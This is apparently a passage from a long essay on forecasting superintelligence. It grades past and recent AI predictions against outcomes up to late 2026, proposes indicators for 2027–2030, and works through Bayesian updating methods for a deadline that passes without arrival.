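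This counts against the model, but it doesn't necessarily support slower forecasts. If a skeptic's model had given the same speed-up a 1% chance, the result would favor Kokotajlo's version by almost 4 to 1, although both models would have given it a low probability. The result most favors people who predicted beforehand that there would be a large speed-up in 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error, including wrong settings and wrong structure, but could not reach strong conclusions.

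The size of the surprise also depends on METR's judgment. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase throughout METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, AI's own contribution is a factor of 1.24 to 2.6. The low end would be much less surprising and give much less reason to change any forecast. A second assessment, preferably at another company, would therefore be more useful than another benchmark record.

### Who came closest

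In October 2026, Todd, a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), compared eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
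| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

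Todd expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, but his forecasts were still much too slow. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate midway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought of gains in percentage points. On a logarithmic curve, the same progress that takes a model from 2% to 4% would take a model from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

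Experts made better forecasts than superforecasters and the public, but still underestimated the speed of progress. Todd found that forecasters would have done well to take what company leaders predicted would happen in six months and assume it would take six to eighteen.

That rule is easy to apply after the fact, because a forecast that was three times too early still passes. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates a similar prediction of his as mostly false. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That had not happened by December 2026, but his deadline is still a year away.

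Todd also made errors in the other direction. He expected the leading companies to have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which now looks too high, although the actual figure may fall within his range. The forecasts about the economy were right. A skeptic who expected high scores and a normal-looking economy has so far done better than Todd's first two rows suggest.

Forecasters have also kept underestimating progress even after learning of their past underestimates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

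### A famous problem solved decades early

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Other forecasts were closer but still too late. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. The median forecast among seventeen forecasters on Metaculus (2024) was December 2035. That question also requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so its official date will be later than the discovery. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027.

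A few people were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. At the end of that year, his forecast looked worse than the median researcher's, but nine months later it looked much better, because it was off by months and the median researcher's was off by almost three decades. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also predicted the advances in mathematics, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

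A 50% chance of a solution by 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026, if the median researcher thought a solution was equally likely in each year until it came. A solution by September 2026 would favor the forecast of someone who had given it a 25% chance over that researcher's by about 6 to 1.

How much this matters for superintelligence depends on why the researchers were wrong. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and in mathematics AI crossed that gap quickly. Anyone who predicted a late date for superintelligence because of that gap should now trust the date less. But a skeptic such as Narayanan, who thinks that work nobody can specify well will be the hardest to automate, has little reason to change his view, because a computer can check a proof. Redwood Research's results give him little reason either, since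 they concern software tasks that are cheap and easy to check.

### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

Two-year forecasts could show whose ten-year forecasts to trust, if the same people tend to be good at both. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) offers the best test of this so far, since its forecasters answered both short-term and long-term questions in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

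Four of the results were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Score on MMLU (exam in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 to 1 |

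The experts gave these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But better language models caused all four, so they are closer to one test than to four, and a single test with an average ratio would favor the experts by only about 3 to 1.

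Outside AI, the experts' optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen.

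The institute then compared each person's short-term accuracy with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero. So the most accurate forecasters didn't share a long-term view that others could adopt.

Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions, since nobody knows yet whose long-term forecasts are accurate, and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that evidence on how well anyone forecasts over long periods is limited. The same problem applies to AI forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines on other kinds.

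More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%, although only five AI experts answered. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

### Indicators for 2027 to 2030

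Better indicators need precise wording and probabilities from both skeptics and people who expect superintelligence soon. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, by Ren and Khoja (2025), provides the wording for dozens of questions, along with their own probabilities. They gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks of eight hours or more, which AI has already done. They gave a 65% chance that by the end of 2028 AI would be running a successful company with at least ten human employees. But Ren and Khoja expect very powerful AI soon, so judging how much a result should count also requires a skeptic's probabilities for the same questions.

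The list below uses the two forecasters from the start of this section, who put the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2036 at 70% and 10%. Their probabilities for each indicator are guesses, which real forecasters should replace with their own before the results come in. A "yes" always favors the 70% forecaster, and a "no" the other.

| Check at the end of | Indicator | 70% forecaster | 10% forecaster | Strength of a "yes" | Strength of a "no" |
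|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Acceleration: an outside evaluator finds a leading developer's models improving at least four times as fast as before October 2025 | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 2027 | Time horizon: a public model completes tasks of one working month half the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2027 | Work that is hard to score: METR's staff consider at least half of a new batch of AI-designed evaluations useful | 70% | 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
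| 2028 | Research automation: AI without people does at least as well as a leading company's best research teams on projects assigned at random | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 2028 | Work that is hard to score: AI runs a company that meets Ren and Khoja's terms, including revenue above $10 million a year | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2030 | Robotics: a crew of robots builds a habitable house without human help | 35% | 10% | 3.5 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
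| 2030 | Growth: US real GDP per person rises at least 6% above its previous peak, by the rules of the growth bet | 30% | 3% | 10 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

The time horizon is the only test whose failure would matter more than its success. On the current trend, it will reach one working month in the autumn of 2027. Even many skeptics expect the trend to continue for a while, so success would change little, but a clear slowdown would be evidence against the 70% forecast.

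Economic growth of 6% would be hard to explain without very capable AI, but both forecasters expect ordinary growth through 2030, so seeing it would do little to separate their forecasts. Progress in robotics is less closely related to whether superintelligence arrives. Ren and Khoja gave the robot-built house a 75% chance by the end of 2033, so its absence in 2030 would hardly be evidence against even their view.

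The research test would be the most informative, but no company has announced one. A "yes" would raise the observer's probability of superintelligence by the end of 2036 from 40% to 60%, and a "no" would lower it to about 24%. The observer should then give the acceleration result less weight, because both indicators depend on whether AI can take over AI research. If governments or companies paused AI development before the end of 2028, a "no" on either indicator would be weak evidence about what AI could have done.

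## What happened when earlier deadlines passed?

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive within a few decades, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is very confident about a date. It is weaker evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2036, because until it arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must be wrong, however skilled the forecaster.

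### Forecasts that missed

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date the forecast to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 counting from the book, and machines were far from being able to do so in either year.

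Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem-solving. But people can have a comparative advantage even over machines that are better at everything. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping and twice as productive at nursing, it still makes sense for the machine to do the books and the person the nursing. So Simon's claim about what machines could do failed, though the essay's forecasts about how people and machines would divide the work did much better. The economist Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that these forecasts "hold up remarkably well".

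In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would bring an explosion in scientific progress in 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He meant one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years.

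All of these dates passed without such a machine. In 1965, Good claimed only that the probability was above 50%, so his forecast's failure is weak evidence against his judgment.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is about thirty years, his deadline was 1997, and he was wrong too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him making a more famous forecast, that a machine would have the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said this, and he may be right, because the article contained errors such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

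Elon Musk's forecast is the most recent to fail. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be “Smarter Than* (Tangermann) reports that he also said "within two years" in the same interview, which extends the deadline to April 2026. By then, AI was better than everyone at some tasks but still worse than ordinary people at others.

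### Forecasts that are hedged, vague or still open

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) predicted that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." One could reasonably argue that the means existed by the 2023 deadline, if that word covers only sufficiently powerful computers. But later in the essay he predicted that superhuman intelligence itself would be created within thirty years, and it had not been by 2023.

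Vinge then noted a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and gave a more careful forecast, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That forecast is still open, and it will be hard to grade because he counted people who work so closely with computers that they "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". Someone could argue that a mathematician using a 2026 model already qualifies.

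Other forecasts have no usable deadline. In a 1957 speech, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that machines would handle the whole range of problems that people do "in a visible future". *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, describes the speech as covering about ten years, but only its narrower predictions had that deadline. One was that a computer would be world chess champion, which took forty years. In 1977 John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, said that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a forecast that can't be proved wrong before 2477.

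Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that such forecasts are often too vague to grade and rarely include probabilities. One exception is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", which *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses as an example of a forecast that people can check as written. But passing the test would not show that a machine was superintelligent.

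| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any human work | 1980 | Failed |
| Good, 1962 | Explosion in machine-driven science | 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | End of 2000 | Missed, but hedged |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Failed |
| McCarthy, 1977 | Human-level AI | 1982 to 2477 | Too vague |
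| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 in the careful version | Failed in the first version, open in the second |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Kurzweil | Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | End of 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI, 2023 | AI beyond experts in most domains is "conceivable" | May 2033 | Open, but too vague to fail |

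### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, using a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI or something similar. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. They called this weak evidence that experts prefer that range. One explanation for such a preference is that the date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions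 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012. They had placed AI about as many years away as the others did, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that newer forecasts might suffer from the same biases. But none of the 95 had come true, and without successful predictions to compare with, we can't conclude from this similarity that predicting AI in twenty years is a mark of a bad forecast.

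Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. Experts who gave an argument instead of relying on intuition counted as non-experts, and non-experts who relied on expert opinion counted as experts. Kurzweil and Good were in both groups.

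Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' fields.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although some contain only a few predictions. People who worked on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years.

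The collection itself was also flawed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* leaves out duplicates, survey results that had been counted as single predictions, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also adds a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. Predictions from before and after 2000 still put AI about equally far ahead, which supports the joke. But all six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than the typical prediction of thirty years. The chance of that happening by luck is 1.6%.

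Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The set is therefore much less informative than 65 independent forecasts would be. People who volunteer a prediction also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts found a difference of roughly a decade between similar people.

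### What forecasters did after a miss

Many forecasters chose a later date. In 1962 Good thought the breakthrough was 16 years away, and in 1970 he thought it was 24 years away. Musk had expected AGI in 2029 before he changed the date to 2025. Late in 2025, *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (Gizmodo, 2025) reported that he now expected it within a couple of years, and perhaps in 2026. In August 2026 he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)" at a superhuman level. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reported that a few weeks later he predicted AI would outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028.

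In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) accuses Musk of quietly pushing back the date and says Musk never replied to two offers of a million-dollar bet. Musk's claim has changed too. The August forecast leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but it requires superhuman performance at everything digital, which might be harder than being "smarter than any one human". If this forecast fails, Musk could again choose a new date and a new definition.

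Moving a date after a miss is reasonable, since anyone who expected AI by 2025 and still expects it has to pick a later year. But a forecaster who doesn't work out what went wrong is likely to repeat the mistake. Kokotajlo and Lifland did better by grading *AI 2027* and using the result to revise their dates.

According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He understood the problem better by then, but his estimate of five to 500 years was too wide to be useful as a forecast.

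Others defend the early forecasts as partly successful. Simon's 1960 essay made good forecasts about jobs, and a computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than he had predicted. Many early AI researchers cared about chess because they thought a machine that mastered it would have captured the core of human intelligence. But the winning machine, Deep Blue, could do almost nothing except play chess, so its victory undermined a main reason for expecting human-level AI soon.

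Most of the field seems to have stopped giving dates. The collection contains only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. If the researchers who learned from the early failures became reluctant to publish forecasts, those who kept publishing would tend to be the most optimistic.

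### Forecasts that AI would take longer

Predictions that AI would not do something by a certain date have failed too. Levermore (2023) compared AI's progress with the dates experts gave in a 2016 survey. AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, but slower at playing games and controlling robots.

In the largest recent error, the median researcher expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem almost three decades later than it did. Marcus correctly rejected Musk's forecast for 2025, but he also dismissed Eric Schmidt's prediction of major advances in mathematics. More broadly, the dates predicted for AI that can do everything have been too early, while many recent predictions for tasks with checkable answers have been too late. Someone who always expects AI to take longer than people say would have done well on the first kind of forecast and badly on the second.

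### "They were always wrong before"

The main lesson of the old forecasts is that an expert's confidence is not enough reason to believe a prediction. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, and they were wrong by decades. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that people should be much less certain about any date for AI. That applies both to predictions that superintelligence will arrive by 2036 and to predictions that it won't.

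The fact that every earlier forecast was wrong is only weak evidence against later ones. Until human-level AI first arrives, every forecast of an earlier arrival will have failed. Everyone who said "not by this date" has therefore been right so far, including people who had terrible reasons. Before September 2026, every forecast that AI would solve a Millennium problem by an earlier date had also been wrong, but that would have been a poor reason to expect another thirty years of failure.

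What does count as evidence is the long wait itself. Suppose someone knows only that researchers founded the field in 1956 and have spent 70 years without reaching human-level AI. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for cases like this, gives

chance of no arrival in the next m years = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

where n is the number of years without success. With n = 70 and m = 10, the chance of no arrival is 71/81, or 88%, which leaves 12% for arrival within ten years. For superintelligence, which is harder, the figure should be lower.

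This rule assumes that the yearly chance never changes and that every possible value was equally plausible at the start. In 1965, after only nine years without success, it would have given a 78% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2000, so Good's "more probable than not" was cautious by that standard. The rule also leaves out everything people have learned about AI since 1956, so 12% is a starting point for someone who knows nothing else.

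Not everyone was overoptimistic. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42%, who have not been wrong, thought it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a debate in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, who asked, "Will I live so long?" People remember Simon's forecast partly because it was bold, so a list of memorable forecasts will make the field look more foolish than it was.

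The skeptics of the 1960s also had good arguments. Muehlhauser found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI largely correct, and says the field barely responded to it. He guesses that a few hours of talking to optimists might have convinced him, but that after more than forty hours of study he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. This suggests judging the forecasts of 2026 by their arguments, including how well their supporters answer critics such as Narayanan.

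The evidence behind those arguments has changed a great deal. In 1962, when nobody had built a machine as intelligent as a small lizard, Good reasoned that if people could build one, they could build a machine as intelligent as a baby at many times the cost, and one as intelligent as Newton for a little more. Shannon noted in 1963 that the largest simulated networks had a few thousand nerve cells, while he believed the brain had ten billion. Simon and Good had no data on how quickly machines were learning to do human work.

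Forecasters in 2026 can measure how long a task AI can complete, how much research it does at Anthropic and how quickly new models improve. A single model can now prove theorems, write software and answer questions about law, whereas each program of the 1960s did one thing. Forecasters also get some feedback now, because many of their predictions resolve within a year or two. Armstrong and Sotala list feedback among the conditions under which experts tend to perform well, and forecasters in the 1960s had almost none.

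Extending a measured trend can still mislead. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended the pattern to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Extending METR's time horizons to 2036 carries a similar risk, although the time horizons at least measure what AI can do.

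Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only work and money, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they can't. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who bases a forecast on growing computing power should therefore explain why no new insight is necessary, or why AI will supply it. Patel, for example, expects automated research to find a way for models to learn on the job, but nobody can reliably predict when that will happen.

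Much of the reasoning about what happens next is also old. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". No machine could then do any useful part of that work, but AI now does a substantial part of it, so the failed forecasts are poor evidence against the claim that AI can speed up AI research. They are a better reason not to be confident in the steps nobody has observed, from faster research to an explosion, and from there to a machine that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

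## How should belief change if the deadline passes without it?

If 2036 ends without superintelligence, most forecasters should give the next ten years a lower chance than they gave the last ten. How much lower depends on what they had expected after 2036 and on why superintelligence didn't arrive. If a treaty prevented it, the new forecast should be very different than if the theory of self-improving AI turned out to be wrong.

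### The chance of arrival, given none so far

Let F(t) be the probability that superintelligence arrives by date t. If it has not arrived by then, the chance that it arrives in the following ten years is

(F(t + 10) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

This is the earlier calculation of the hazard rate, with ten years in place of one.

A forecast can be updated after a period of any length, even before its deadline. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity updated in October 2026, very roughly gives a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If 2029 ends without such AI, the forecast for its arrival before 2036 should fall from 70% to (70% − 40%) / (1 − 40%), or 50%, even if there is no other news.

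A ten-year forecast can stay the same after ten years without superintelligence. The earlier forecaster, who assumes a steady 6% chance each year, puts the chance of superintelligence at 46% by the end of 2036 and 71% by the end of 2046. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, the formula gives (71 − 46) / (100 − 46), or a 46% chance over the next ten years. This forecaster learns nothing from the wait because they were already certain of the yearly chance.

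Few people have good reason to be that certain. Suppose an observer gives 60% credence to a fast view, on which superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and 40% to a slow view, on which it has a 1% chance. The chance of arrival within ten years is 89% on the fast view and about 10% on the slow one, so the observer's forecast is 57%.

If ten years pass without superintelligence, the observer should trust the fast view much less. The chance of waiting that long was 10.7% on the fast view and 90.4% on the slow one. Multiplying by the starting credences gives 6.4% and 36.2%, so the fast view's probability is now 6.4 / 42.6, or 15%. The chance of arrival in the next ten years is then 22%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the fast view is right and the delay was due to chance.

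Three empty years do less damage. The fast view falls to 44%, and the chance for the next ten years to 45%.

### What seventy years of waiting can show

The forecast from Laplace's rule of succession changes much less after a decade without human-level AI. After seventy years of failure, the rule gives a 12.3% chance of human-level AI in the next ten years, and after eighty years the chance is still 11.0%. Ten years without it count heavily against the fast view because half of that view's probability falls in roughly the first three. They lower the Laplace forecast less because it already takes seventy years of failure into account.

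Davidson thought Laplace's rule was too optimistic (*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, 2021). He also forecast to the end of 2036, but for AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. The rule gave a probability of 20%. But it also implied that the AI researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the ten-year figure rose to 99%, although nothing about the research had changed.

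Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability that the forecaster chooses based on similar projects. For example, he listed eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, with a median completion time of 75 years. He considered all such comparisons weak, but they led him to favor a first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle.

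If the first-trial probability is 1 in N, and belief responds to failure at the rate Davidson preferred, the chance of success in the next m years after n failed years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

| First-trial probability | Next ten years, after 70 failures | Next ten years, after 80 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
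| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns almost nothing from another ten years without it. Davidson similarly concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not a strong reason for a low forecast. A forecaster would put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% only if they had thought from the beginning that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

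The size of the change also depends on the start date. Davidson also tried counting from 2000, around when he thought computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Under Laplace's rule, AGI then has a 27% chance of arriving in the ten years from 2026, and a 21% chance in the ten years from 2036 if it still hasn't arrived. A decade without AGI lowers the chance by six points instead of one because it is a larger part of the record.

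Davidson also tried defining a trial as a percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems, instead of as a calendar year. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 contained many more trials. His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with research work and 15% with computing power. Combining them, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he got 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

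One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, called the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was, which is a fair criticism of the exact percentages. As Davidson acknowledged, the method also ignores all evidence about how close AI is to the goal, as Laplace's rule does. That makes 8% a poor estimate today. The method is more useful for showing how little the passing of time without success should, by itself, change a forecast that was low to begin with.

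### The next drawer and the whole desk

People find this kind of updating hard even when the numbers are simple. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave 61 students in Massachusetts problems about searching and waiting. In one, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, where it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. Someone opens the drawers one by one and doesn't find it. The students were asked how likely the letter was to be in the desk at all, and how likely it was to be in the next drawer.

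If a letter is equally likely to be in any of ten places, eight of them drawers in a desk, there is an 80% chance that it is in the desk and a 10% chance that it is in the first drawer. After four empty drawers, six places remain, and four of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen to 17%. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%.

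None of the 61 students gave a correct set of numbers for either question, and only 12 saw that one chance falls while the other rises. In two thirds of the answers, students kept one of the chances fixed. Some insisted that the chance for the desk stayed at 80%. Others kept the chance for each remaining drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 percentage points from the chance for the desk for every empty drawer.

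When Falk and colleagues drew the two outside places as locked drawers in the desk, 18 of 54 new students answered correctly. But none of them could then solve the same problem when it was about a late-night bus that might have stopped running.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives superintelligence a 6% chance of arriving in each calendar year from 2027 to 2036, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, 70 points of the original probability remain, 30 of them for 2032 to 2036. The forecaster should then lower the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 from 60% to 30/70, or 43%, but raise the chance of arrival in 2032 from 6% to 6/70, or 8.6%.

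The yearly chance rises here only because the forecaster spread the probability evenly. In the made-up distribution that peaks in 2029, the yearly chance and the chance of arrival by the deadline both fall after the peak.

Someone certain that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2036 would grow more confident, with each year that passed without it, that it would arrive the next year. They would enter 2036 giving it a 100% chance of arriving that year, however many years had passed without it. Falk and colleagues mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes reasons this way. He is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each bust he smashes without finding it makes him more confident about the next.

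### Why it did not arrive

A year without superintelligence is stronger evidence against the fast view if developers had plenty of chips and nobody restrained them than if a ban was in place. The mixture of fast and slow views treats all such years alike.

| Explanation | Forecasts it damages most | Yearly chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power or money ran short | Those that extended the growth of computing power | Falls, until growth resumes |
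| Algorithms stopped improving | Those that assumed no new insight was necessary | Low until a breakthrough |
| AI took over AI research, but progress did not accelerate | Those that expected an intelligence explosion | May rise for a few years, then falls |
| Governments or companies paused development | Those that gave a pause little chance | Rises when the pause ends |
| People disagree about whether it arrived | Those that expected AI to be nowhere close | High |

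A shortage of computing power is the most predictable of these. 80,000 Hours estimates that from 2029 the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year. Production of AI chips has grown much faster than that by taking capacity from phones, but AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing power for AI would grow about 50% a year instead of tripling.

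At that rate, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, it might take five to seven. 80,000 Hours therefore expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall substantially if AI hasn't become good enough to push past these limits by about 2028–2032. Davidson's method leads to the same conclusion if each doubling of computing power counts as a trial. Computing power doubles about 1.6 times a year when it grows threefold annually, but only about 0.6 times when it grows 50%, so the yearly chance falls by more than half.

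Better algorithms might make up for some of the slowdown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, predicted that extra investment in algorithms would partly compensate for limits on computing power.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is more pessimistic. It calculated from OpenAI's spending projections that AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

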